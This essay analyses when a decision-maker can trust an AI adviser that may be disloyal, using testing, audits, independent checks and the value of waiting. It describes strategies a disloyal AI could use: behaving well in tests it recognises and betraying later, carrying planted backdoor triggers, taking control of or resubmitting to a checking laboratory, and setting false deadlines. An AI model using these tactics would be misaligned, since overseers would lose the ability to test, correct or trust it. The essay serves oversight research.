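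In Bils and colleagues' model, a listening enemy always has some chance of striking, unlike the disloyal candidate in his first three rounds. Each quiet round is therefore evidence that nobody is listening, and the target grows less suspicious. But as its suspicion falls, the target writes more openly, which makes its messages more valuable to an enemy who has been waiting. Suppose sending a false message harms the target a fifth as much as having the enemy act on exactly the right information instead of exactly the wrong information. Once the target thinks the chance that an enemy is listening is 20 per cent or less, it writes with complete honesty, and a listening enemy is certain to strike.

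An agency could easily drift the same way. After a good first year, it might stop having engineers rework the adviser's smaller recommendations, and after a second, it might give the adviser data it had previously withheld. Disloyalty would then be less likely, but a disloyal adviser could do more damage.

A record can mislead about loyal advisers too. In Morris (2001), *Political Correctness*, the adviser wants exactly what the listener wants, but the listener suspects it of a bias towards one decision. Honestly recommending that decision makes the adviser look biased and reduces its later influence, so it has a reason to lie. If it cares enough about its reputation, its advice conveys no information. Similarly, if everyone at the agency is watching for an adviser that is too keen to launch, a loyal adviser might recommend holding in minor cases where launching would have been right. The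 director would then have a reassuringly cautious record that a disloyal adviser could also have produced.

### Raising the stakes slowly

If a disloyal adviser would wait for large stakes before betraying the agency, the agency might try to make waiting unattractive. Suppose the adviser can betray the agency only once, gains the amount at stake when it does, and has a 0.8 chance of still being in use at the next decision, because the agency might replace it, retrain it or switch to a competitor. The adviser then expects to gain more by betraying the agency now than at the next decision if today's stake is more than 0.8 of the next one. The agency can therefore raise the stakes by nearly 25 per cent at each step without giving the adviser a reason to wait. Going from a stake of 1 to a stake of 99 would take 21 steps, and a disloyal adviser would do best to betray the agency at the start,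 when it can do the least harm.

This schedule pushes h to zero at the first step, as the director wants, but it only works if the adviser expects that it may not survive to the next decision. If its chance of surviving were 0.99, the agency would need 458 steps, and if it were certain to survive, no rising schedule would work. A single large jump in the stakes also undoes the effect. If the agency went straight from a regional pilot with 5 at stake to a launch with 99 at stake, a disloyal adviser would have reason to behave throughout the pilot, unless its chance of surviving until the launch was below about 5 per cent.

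The adviser also has to believe that the director will keep to the schedule. After ten clean steps she will be tempted to skip the remaining eleven, and an adviser that expects this will wait. Watson's papers on partners who begin with small stakes handle this problem in different ways, according to Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020). One assumes that the partners commit to the whole schedule, and another looks for a schedule that they would not want to renegotiate. The 2020 paper, *Starting small to communicate*, also describes experiments by Andreoni and Samuelson in which people played a two-round game of cooperation. The results supported the prediction that starting small pays best, and in a later experiment people who could set the stakes themselves chose to start small.

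Increasing stakes can also serve to keep a biased party behaving well instead of exposing it. In Atakan and colleagues' model, the person who receives the advice is the one with the hidden motive. When the possible bias is large, the best arrangement leaves most of the stakes for later rounds, and a larger bias calls for a smaller start and faster growth. This gives a biased listener a reason to behave well early on, because so much is still to come. The adviser prefers dealing with a biased listener to exposing one, so good behaviour is enough. The director needs exposure, because good behaviour that lasts only until the launch is of no use to her. An agency that starts small and expands quickly may be giving a disloyal system a reason to behave, while believing that it is testing the system's loyalty.

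### How good does a test have to be?

A test is an occasion that the agency stages for itself. It doesn't have to wait for the adviser to face a hard case, and nobody gets hurt if the adviser fails. Suppose that loyal advisers always pass a certain test, that the test catches a fraction c of disloyal ones, and that any disloyal adviser that slips through will do its worst on the night. The probability of loyalty after a pass is then

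a / (a + (1 − a) × (1 − c)).

If the director starts with a 0.9 probability that the adviser is loyal, a pass raises it above the trust threshold only if c, the share of disloyal advisers the test catches, is more than 7/11, or about 64 per cent. In odds, she starts at 9 to 1 and needs 24.75 to 1, so a loyal adviser has to be at least 2.75 times as likely to pass as a disloyal one. After a pass on a test that catches 80 per cent, following the adviser is worth 0.35. After a pass on a test that catches half, it is worth −0.28, so she should hold even though the probability that the adviser is loyal is 0.947.

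The requirement rises a little if loyal advisers sometimes fail the test. If loyal advisers pass only nine times in ten, the test has to catch 67 per cent of disloyal ones. The requirement rises much more if the director starts with less trust. If a is one half, the test has to catch 96 per cent.

Sixty-four per cent might not be demanding for an adviser that behaved the same way in tests and in use, but evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, makes it hard to meet. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, point to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, when it came out that software in some of the company's diesel cars could detect an emissions test. The regulators' instruments worked, but they were measuring cars that could detect when they were being tested.

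A test can lose much of its value even if disloyal advisers recognise it only some of the time. Suppose a test would catch 80 per cent of disloyal advisers if they all mistook it for a real situation. If they recognise it more than about one time in five, it catches less than 64 per cent of them, and a pass is no longer enough. The director has to know both how many the test would catch if none recognised it and how often they do recognise it, and an adviser that recognises a test has every reason to hide that.

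### Tests that a system cannot tell from the real task

The obvious remedy is to make the test and the task look identical. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, worked out what this would achieve. In their model, a person runs a system that may be disloyal through N tests, then decides whether to use it for a real task. In each test, and in the task, the system can do what she wants or what a disloyal system would prefer. If the system can tell the tests from the task, the tests are worthless, because a disloyal system will behave well in every test and then betray her in the task.

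Unlike a person taking an exam, software may not remember its earlier tests, because an agency can run many copies from the same starting state or reset one copy after every run. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. Even if the system has information that there will be ten tests and one real task, it can't distinguish between them, so it has to follow the same policy in all eleven. It can vary its behaviour only by randomising, with the same probability p of behaving well each time.

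Suppose she uses the system only if it behaves well in all N tests. A disloyal system that always misbehaves will never get the task. One that always behaves well will get it and then do the job properly, which Chen and colleagues assume is worse for it than not getting the task at all. Let doing the job properly cost it 1 and betrayal gain it R. Its expected gain is

pᴺ × ((1 − p) × R − p),

which is highest when

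p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

This probability, p, lies strictly between 0 and 1, so every test has some chance of exposing a disloyal system. Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect. The same p applies to the real task, so a disloyal system that passes the test may still behave well there, which they call the disciplining effect. The table shows both effects for a system that gains nine times as much from betrayal as it loses by doing the job properly.

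| Number of tests | Chance that a disloyal system passes them all | Chance that it passes them all and then betrays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 25% |
| 2 | 36% | 14% |
| 10 | 13% | 2.4% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 0.02% |

Suppose the agency's engineers could stage launch decisions in which they knew that launching would be wrong, and which the adviser could not tell apart from tonight's. With a at 0.9, the director can reasonably follow the adviser if the chance that a disloyal one passes and then betrays her is below 4/11, the same 36 per cent as before. One test would be enough, because the chance of passing it and then betraying her is p × (1 − p), which is never more than a quarter, whatever the system stands to gain. With a at one half, nine tests would be enough. So few tests are needed, and nearly all of the difficulty is in building one that the system cannot recognise.

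Chen and colleagues also describe a case in which a system is worth using even if it is disloyal. Suppose the person gains as much from good behaviour as she loses from betrayal, and R is 4. A disloyal system will then behave well up to four-fifths of the time to get the task. She can announce that she will use any system that behaves well in just under 80 per cent of a long series of tests. A disloyal system will behave well just often enough to qualify, and will do the same on the real task because it can't tell it from a test. On average she gains about 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 by using it, compared with nothing if she turns it away. This won't help the director. At stakes of 1 to 99, a disloyal system is worth using only if it behaves well more than 99 per cent of the time.

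### What happens if the tester can change her mind

Those results assume that the person fixes the number of tests and the passing standard in advance and keeps to them. Screening doesn't depend on this commitment, because she wants to follow the rule anyway. She wants to use the system after a long enough run of good behaviour, and doesn't want to use it after one bad result.

Disciplining disloyal systems depends on the decision-maker's ability to commit in advance. Otherwise, if she expected to profit from a system she knew to be disloyal, she would use it whatever the tests showed. A disloyal system that foresaw this would have no reason to behave well, and then she would no longer want to use it. Chen and colleagues show that, without commitment, she can never do better than if she could identify every disloyal system and reject it.

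If the agency can't erase the adviser's memory, it could still hide the real decision by drawing the number of tests at random, say from 0 to 99 with equal chances. The adviser would know how many decisions it had faced but not whether the next one was real. Chen and colleagues find that a disloyal system does best in a scheme like this by misbehaving at the first decision, so the agency would catch it unless the number drawn was zero.

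A draw of zero obliges the director to follow an adviser that she hasn't tested. When a is 0.9, following it is worth −1.26, so she would surely refuse. An adviser that expects her to refuse knows that its first decision must be a test. The whole scheme also fails by similar reasoning backward from the last decision. The hundredth decision would have to be real, so a disloyal adviser would betray her there, and she would not let it get that far unless she had trusted it to begin with. That makes the ninety-ninth the last that could be real, and so on down to the first. Chen and colleagues prove that when the system remembers and the person can't commit, tests gain her nothing over acting on her original opinion.

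### One clue that appears only in real use

No agency could make its tests look exactly like a launch. The timing of the data or the wording of a request would differ slightly, and a system might detect the difference. Chen and colleagues show that screening can still work if every clue the system might see in the real task also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. A disloyal system must misbehave after at least one of these clues, or it would gain nothing from getting the task. With enough tests, that clue will appear and the system will expose itself.

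Catching a disloyal system may take a great many tests. If a disloyal adviser betrays the agency only when it sees a clue that appears in one test in a thousand, the agency needs 1,012 tests to have a 64 per cent chance of catching it.

The guarantee fails completely if some clue appears only in the real task. A launch that happens once has many such clues. The adviser might see a signed order from the board or a live connection to the switching stations, and engineers can't put the real thing into a simulation. They could partly address this by running their tests on live data, with real orders that somebody later cancels. Someone who tampers with the adviser beforehand has an easier job, because he can choose a trigger that no tester would think of. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic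 assumptions, the party who trains a model can plant behaviour in it that no efficient testing will find.

In the model, the disloyal system also has to know the rules of the testing scheme and work out its best policy. With one repeated choice this takes a line of algebra, but Tewolde and colleagues note that finding the best policy under imperfect recall is computationally intractable in general. They built 61 problems of this type, some of them about testing AI agents in simulation, and a commercial program that guarantees the best answer could solve only tiny ones. Faster methods find a policy that the agent cannot improve by changing one choice at a time, but it may not be the best policy. A disloyal system in a complicated testing scheme may therefore make mistakes. If it can't recognise the real task, these mistakes do the director little harm, because a policy that gets it through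 more tests also makes it behave better on the real task.

### Auditing a system from the inside

So far the director has only watched what the adviser does, but auditors can also examine how it works and what its developers trained it on. These may be harder for a disloyal system to disguise than its answers. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried such an audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to do whatever it had learned automated scorers reward, including behavior they reward by mistake. Then they gave the model to four teams who didn't know about this objective.

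Three of the teams could inspect the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found the objective by tracing features inside the network, provoking the model into revealing answers and searching the data. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find the objective. The director has even less evidence than the fourth team had, because she sees only one word on her screen.

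Four teams examined one model, so the result shows how much access matters but not what share of disloyal systems an audit would catch. Three successes in four therefore don't show that an audit meets the 64 per cent threshold.

The hidden objective in this experiment also differs from the disloyalty Sobel described. The model was pursuing a badly specified aim, a high score, which its trainers had deliberately allowed to diverge from what users want. It wasn't serving an enemy or waiting for a large stake. Such an adviser is still disloyal, but it leaves different evidence. Suppose its developers had marked each past recommendation as correct if nothing went wrong within a year. The adviser would learn to approve projects that fail in the second year, and it would approve small ones as readily as large ones. It has no reason to hold back when little is at stake, so h is less than 1 and a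 long record will eventually expose it, provided that somebody keeps watching after the first year. The remedy is also simpler, since the developers can change the marking scheme.

A disloyal adviser that waits to act leaves no such trail, and the agency can estimate its auditors' chances of catching one only by planting disloyal systems for them to find. If the auditors found all seven of seven different planted systems, that would be fairly good evidence that their success rate is above 64 per cent, because at that rate they would find all seven only about 4 per cent of the time. The experiment is feasible, but its result applies to the adviser only if the planted systems hide as well as the adviser would, and engineers can plant only the kinds of disloyalty they know how to build.

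## What is an independent check worth, and is it worth the delay?

An agency that cannot tell whether its adviser is loyal can still ask someone else. Suppose an outside laboratory offers to model the new grid system on its own equipment and report either "launch" or "hold". The report would be correct nine times in ten, both when launching is the right choice and when it is not, but it would take a week. The director has to decide whether to wait without knowing what the report will say.

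### Why free information cannot hurt

The value of information depends on what the decision-maker would do with each possible answer. If the director decides without the laboratory, she has to pick one action and accept its average value over everything the report might have said. If she waits, she can pick the best action for each report. Let P(e) be the probability of report e, and V(x | e) the expected value of action x once she has that report. The two values are

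with the report: Σ P(e) × max V(x | e)

without it: max Σ P(e) × V(x | e)

The expected value of deciding with the report is never smaller than without it, because she can ignore the report and act as she would have anyway. It is larger if at least one possible report would make her choose differently. So a Bayesian, meaning someone who updates by Bayes' rule and then maximises expected value, never expects to lose by accepting free evidence. The statistician I. J. Good published this argument in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), though Janina Hosiasson had proved the central result in 1931.

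The theorem's conclusion is "clearly false" without its conditions, according to *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. The evidence has to be free in every sense, and the philosopher Wheeler argues that the supposed exceptions all involve a hidden downside to learning. For the director, ordering the report would have such a downside if it alerted someone who could then tamper with the grid. The proof also assumes that she will respond correctly to what she learns. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that people who are unsure of this can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant evidence. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem can also fail for people without precise probabilities.

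Good compared having some information with having none, while David Blackwell, in the early 1950s, compared one source of information with another. He considered one source more informative than a second if adding noise to the first source's reports could reproduce the second's. A sensor that is right 95 times in 100 is more informative than one that is right 90 times, because reversing one in eighteen of its readings at random would turn it into the worse sensor. Nobody should therefore prefer the worse sensor, whatever their stakes or starting opinions.

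Blackwell also proved that if neither source is a noisy version of the other, which one is better depends on the stakes of the decision. One laboratory might never approve a wrong launch but miss half of the right ones, while another approves every right launch but also one in ten wrong ones. At the director's stakes, the strict laboratory is worth 0.4 by itself and the lenient one nothing. If a wrong launch meant a loss of 1 instead of 99, the strict laboratory would be worth nothing and the lenient one 0.18.

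### Two sources that are worthless alone

By itself, the 90-per-cent laboratory is worthless to the director, as is the adviser when a is 0.9, because a recommendation to launch from either one would raise her odds only to 36 to 1, and she needs 99 to 1. But if both recommend launching and their errors are independent, her odds rise to 4 × 9 × 9 = 324 to 1.

Suppose she launches only if both recommend it. They will both do so with probability 0.81 when launching is right and 0.01 when it is wrong, so the rule is worth

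0.8 × 0.81 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.01 × 99 = 0.648 − 0.198 = 0.45,

compared with 0 for holding. She should wait for the laboratory if the delay costs less than 0.45. That is the figure if she has to order the report before she reads the adviser's recommendation. With "launch" already on her screen, the report is worth about 0.61, because there is no longer a chance that the adviser will say "hold" and make it useless.

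The calculation assumes that a disloyal adviser always reports the reverse of the truth. If the adviser cannot influence the laboratory, that is the worst it can do under this rule, so she can count on an average of at least 0.45 however a disloyal adviser behaves.

Two such laboratories and no adviser would also be worth 0.45. The adviser knows the answer and the laboratories can only estimate it, but each of the three has a one-in-ten chance of misleading her. An adviser that is loyal with probability 0.9 is therefore worth the same as one 90-per-cent check. If she wants more evidence, adding a third laboratory and launching only if all three agree would raise the value to 0.56. Asking the adviser again would add nothing, because a disloyal adviser will still be disloyal the second time.

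Requiring unanimity can be too strict. With four laboratories, launching when at least three recommend it is worth 0.68, but launching only when all four agree is worth 0.52, because each laboratory's veto also blocks some good launches.

### When the adviser can reach the check

Now suppose that a disloyal adviser would also control the laboratory's report 30 per cent of the time, perhaps because the laboratory sometimes downloads its grid data from a server that the adviser maintains. If the adviser is disloyal and launching is wrong, the laboratory recommends launching with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, up from 0.1. The gain from right launches is still 0.648, because a disloyal adviser was already blocking those. But the expected loss from wrong ones rises to

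0.2 × 0.1 × 0.37 × 99 = 0.733,

so launching when both recommend it is worth 0.648 − 0.733, or about −0.08. The check no longer justifies a launch. If the director knows about the link, she can go back to holding and lose nothing, which is all that Good's theorem promises. If she doesn't, she will launch on evidence that is too weak.

The table shows how accuracy and independence trade off. In each case, she launches only if the adviser and the laboratory both recommend it.

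| How often the laboratory is right when nobody interferes | How often a disloyal adviser controls it | Value of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Never | 0.45 |
| 80% | Never | 0.18 |
| 90% | 10% of the time | 0.27 |
| 90% | 30% of the time | −0.08 |
| 95% | 30% of the time | 0.02 |

A mediocre laboratory whose reports the adviser can't control is worth more than an excellent one whose reports it sometimes can. With the 90-per-cent laboratory, the rule stops being worth following once a disloyal adviser controls the report about a quarter of the time.

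A disloyal adviser may not need to control the laboratory if it can revise a bad proposal and submit it again. If the laboratory's errors on each version are unrelated, at least one of four versions will get through 34 per cent of the time, which is enough to make the check worthless. The director therefore needs to know how many times the laboratory has been asked and what it answered each time.

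### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers have tried to make errors independent by having several teams each write their own version of the same program. In N-version programming, these versions run side by side and the system uses the majority answer. If two versions each fail once in a thousand cases, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million cases.

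*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and Knight and Leveson then ran each one on a million more.

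Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Taking programs from two universities didn't help, since all the common faults that Knight and Leveson found in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

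The students had made the same mistakes without talking to each other. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at an end. More than one student forgot to check for zero. Knight and Leveson were careful not to claim too much from one small program. They concluded that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but that this doesn't make them useless.

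In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. The most common fault, found in many programs, was drawing the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them.

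Majority voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three failed 131 times. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed more than 10,000 times. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because voting cannot correct a fault that most of the programs in the group share. Voting greatly helps an organisation that runs a program every day, but for the director, shared faults are the main remaining danger.

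Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. The director's problem is even harder, because she needs to know what the laboratory would report when the adviser is disloyal, and she has no confirmed cases of disloyalty to learn from.

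### Do AI systems from different companies make different mistakes?

An obvious way to check an AI adviser is to ask another company's AI system. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had been guessing. Mistakes were more alike between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, whoever made them. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

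Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models after correcting for chance agreement. They also had models judge each other's answers, which is close to what the director wants a check to do. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own. For example, one large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers correct 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model's 67 per cent, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, at 51 per cent to 41.

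Newer studies have found strong links in other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among people. If n sources are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation r, averaging them is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent sources. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that 30 rough numerical estimates from different small models were worth only 1.65 independent ones.

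Taking a majority vote among models doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

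A different brand name is weak evidence that a model is an independent check. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to companies training on overlapping public data, building on shared base models and testing against the same benchmarks. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from another model family shared no fewer errors with the judge it was meant to replace. The auditors whose errors differed most from the judge's improved the results most, though the comparison covers only six arrangements.

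*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) is somewhat more encouraging. Combining a review by the same model in a fresh session with one by a different model caught 56.7 per cent of known errors, a higher share than two fresh-session reviews by the same model caught. But the experiment had only one reviewer at each level of ability, so it can't separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a better one.

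All of these studies measured honest mistakes. Models that misread Colombian law in the same way need not both be disloyal, and models that make quite different mistakes may still be open to the same intruder. The studies give the director good reason to doubt that a second AI system is independent, but she can't use them to estimate whether a disloyal adviser would control it 3 per cent of the time or 30.

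### How a second check can lower safety

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which discusses guards at nuclear facilities, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra safeguards can make an organisation less safe. Each additional guard is another possible insider threat, and extra parts can interact in ways nobody planned for. People who know someone else is checking may take less care, and an organisation that feels safer may take larger risks.

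A little of this would spoil the director's check. If she used two laboratories and each relied on the other enough to lower its accuracy from 90 to 83 per cent, launching when they agreed would no longer be worthwhile. If the laboratories stayed accurate but the agency, reassured by having them, began to propose systems of which only 60 per cent were right to launch, the value of the rule would fall from 0.45 to 0.09.

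Sagan disagreed with an established view. Martin Landau had argued in 1969 that duplication can make an organisation more reliable than any of its parts. Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley later described overlapping checks as one reason aircraft carriers have fewer accidents than such dangerous work would suggest. Sagan did not conclude that organisations should give up backups.

The value of an independent check depends heavily on what a single bad component can do. One corrupt guard may be able to steal nuclear material, so hiring more guards can add to the danger. But under the director's rule, a corrupt laboratory can block a launch but can't cause one unless the adviser also recommends it. That protection would disappear if either source could authorise a launch alone, or if the laboratory needed access to the switching stations to do its work.

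Knight and Leveson describe a railway system built on the same principle. Two programs controlled signals in the Gothenburg area, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. This is a sensible response because a stopped train is usually safe. The director can likewise hold the launch when two checks disagree, as long as holding is safe too.

### Two sensors that work by different physics

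Missile warning systems can check a warning independently by using sensors that rely on different physics. Under an American practice called dual phenomenology, two such kinds of sensor have to confirm a missile attack before officers treat the warning as valid. Satellites detect the heat of rocket exhaust soon after launch, and ground radars later detect radio waves reflected from the missiles once they rise above the horizon. Sunlight glinting off clouds may look like a rocket to an infrared sensor, but it doesn't produce a radar echo. Checks of this kind have helped people recognise false alarms.

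Suppose satellites and radars each give a false alarm on one day in a hundred. If the alarms are independent, both will occur on the same day about once in 27 years. But if a fault in a shared computer shows a false attack on both displays once a year, almost every joint false alarm will come from that fault. Better satellites and radars would not prevent this common-cause failure, because the fault is in the computer they share.

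A system that merges the two sensors' data could create such a common cause. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes Pentagon work on AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts miss. Agahi notes that AI could help operators recognise faulty sensors and rule out false alarms. But if officers saw only the AI's combined conclusion, a single error or intrusion could make the satellites and radars appear to agree. To keep the benefit of two sensors, officers would still need to see what each one reported before the AI combined the data.

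The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for regular independent reviews that look beyond the final launch order. AI supports intelligence analysis and targeting, so it could shape how leaders interpret a warning even if a person decides whether to launch.

### Finding the links between two sources

To judge how independent the laboratory is, the director can estimate a single probability, that the laboratory would still approve if the adviser were disloyal and launching were wrong. With a laboratory as accurate as hers, that probability has to be below about 33 per cent for the check to justify launching. She can estimate it by tracing where the report comes from, how it reaches her and who benefits from it.

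If the laboratory uses the adviser's simulation results, it can find mistakes in the adviser's reasoning but not false data. To detect false data, it needs its own measurements of the grid. She should also check whether systems sold under different company names share a source, such as a base model or contractor. She should include the company that built the new grid system in this check, because it may have supplied software to both the adviser and the laboratory.

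Even if both sources are sound, their reports may travel through the same channel. Anyone who controls the agency's network could make both reports read "launch" on the director's screen. The director could avoid this by sending someone she trusts to collect the laboratory's result in person.

Incentives can link sources that have never been in contact. If the adviser's owner earns a fee when the system launches and the laboratory gets a maintenance contract, both have a reason to approve. The director should also ask who chose the laboratory, since a disloyal adviser could recommend the one most likely to agree with it. A source with a weak link to the adviser can still be useful. In the table, the check was worth 0.27 when a disloyal adviser controlled it 10 per cent of the time.

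### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, both from 1974, explain why an irreversible choice calls for extra caution when more information is on its way. A country can leave a valley wild this year and still dam it next year, but once it builds the dam, it can't get the valley back. Leaving the valley wild therefore has an additional option value, because the country can decide later with better information. Comparing "build now" with "never build" leaves this value out.

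Suppose a wrong launch would be irreversible but the director would lose only 3 from it. Launching tonight would be worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which is better than never launching. But if she could find out for certain within a month whether launching was right, she would launch only in the good cases, and waiting would be worth 0.8 minus any loss from the delay. Even if the delay reduced the gain from a right launch by a tenth, waiting would be worth 0.72.

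Waiting has no option value if she will learn nothing that could change her decision, and a month's delay then only postpones the gain. Waiting also has little option value if the staff could easily reverse a bad launch, because they could start the system, watch it and switch it off if necessary. If the agency can learn about a system only by running it, it should look for a small trial that it can stop.

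At the director's actual stakes, she would hold without the laboratory's report, so waiting a week for it doesn't lose her any benefits from the new grid that she would otherwise have had. Even if the delay reduced the gain from a right launch by two-thirds, ordering the report and launching only on agreement would still be slightly better than holding for good.

Holding can be irreversible too, as it was for the commander who believed that enemy missiles were in flight. The wrong choice would lose 99 either way, and the expected value was −19 for launching at once and −79.2 for holding. Finding out in time whether the attack was real would raise the expected value to 0.8. But suppose a real attack has probability w of destroying the commander's means of responding before the answer arrives. Waiting is then worth 0.8 − 80w, which is better than launching at once if w is below about 25 per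 cent. A short wait for reliable information may therefore be right even under attack, but a long one may not be.

### A dispute about waiting for superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI far more capable than people. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because people keep dying of disease and old age while the world waits. Suppose people have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence worked well. If the only choices were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy unless it had more than a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. A wrong launch would lose 40 years and a right one would gain 1,360, so the probability that launching is right would have to exceed a launch threshold of only 40/1,400, or about 3 per cent.

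People who can launch later should compare the extra safety with the deaths during the delay. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a yearly death rate of about 2.5 per cent, so waiting another year is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of surviving the launch by more than 2.5 per cent in relative terms. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and safety research removes 15 per cent of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting raises the chance of survival from 80 to 83 per cent, a relative gain of almost 4 per cent, and waiting remains worthwhile for about two and a half years. If research removed only 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, it would be better to launch at once, and if it removed 90 per cent, it would be best to launch after a little over a year.

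This simplified version of Bostrom's model shows why he finds that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an earlier launch. He expects progress to be fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In many of the cases he considers, the best plan is to finish the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before launching.

Bostrom also considers the case where nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Researchers test it each time they have reduced its risk by a fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment. The best plan is then to launch early if the tests go well and keep working if they don't. But this plan depends on a dangerous system not hiding the danger. A disloyal system that recognised the tests could pass every one, leading researchers to launch it sooner.

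Much of the criticism is that Bostrom's model counts only people who are alive now. For someone who also cares about future generations, extinction loses far more, while a delay of several decades loses relatively little. Bostrom's earlier work had shown that very long delays can be justified on that view if they make extinction less likely. When a reader questioned the focus on existing people in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not argue that this was the correct stance. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

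Other disagreements are about the facts. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose call for a global ban Bostrom is answering, think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. If the risk were that high and safety research could barely reduce it, never launching would also be the best choice under Bostrom's model. He acknowledges that an effective treatment for ageing would justify a much longer wait, because most people could then expect to live through the wait. But he warns that a pause could drive research underground, or let computing power build up, making progress more sudden when the pause ends.

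### When the adviser sets the deadline

The director's estimate of how much harm a delay would do may come from the adviser. The laboratory has a 90 per cent chance of rejecting a wrong launch, so a disloyal adviser has good reason to persuade her that there is no time to ask the laboratory, perhaps by reporting that the old grid will fail by morning.

If holding is safe, a deadline gives her no reason to launch. Following the adviser without the laboratory is worth −1.26, so if the laboratory can't report in time, she should hold. To get her to launch, the adviser therefore has to persuade her that holding is dangerous too. With "launch" on her screen, the odds are 36 to 1 that launching is right, so launching becomes the better choice if she believes she would lose more than 1.75 by holding when launching is right. That is far less than the 99 she could lose by launching when she shouldn't.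 She should get the estimate of the loss from holding from someone the adviser can't influence, such as the engineers who run the old grid.

The adviser may also create a real deadline. If it could have finished the analysis in a day but delivers it an hour before the board decides, nobody has time to check it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative raises a related concern that AI could speed up decisions in a nuclear crisis so much that people have to rely on it to keep up. When holding off is more dangerous than launching, a disloyal adviser would instead keep asking for one more test.

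## Can advice be used without knowing which adviser is loyal?

The director may never find out which of her sources is loyal, but she can sometimes use their advice anyway. She can consult enough advisers that the loyal ones outvote the rest, or accept only answers that come with a proof she can check. She can also consult advisers whose owners want opposite things, so that one of them has a reason to tell her what another would hide. All of these approaches rest on assumptions, for example about how many advisers are disloyal, and those assumptions may be false if advisers collude.

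### Three generals and one traitor

Engineers often make a computer more reliable by having several processors calculate the same result and vote on it. The vote can fail if a faulty part sends different values to different processors. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease illustrate this fault with a story about an army surrounding a city. A commander sends each of his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat, but some of the generals are traitors, possibly including the commander. The loyal lieutenants all have to obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it has to be the order he sent.

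With three generals, a single traitor can defeat any method. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", and Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, so he must act the same way in both. If the commander is loyal, Lieutenant 1 must attack, so he must obey the commander whatever Lieutenant 2 tells him. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat if the commander tells him to. A disloyal commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

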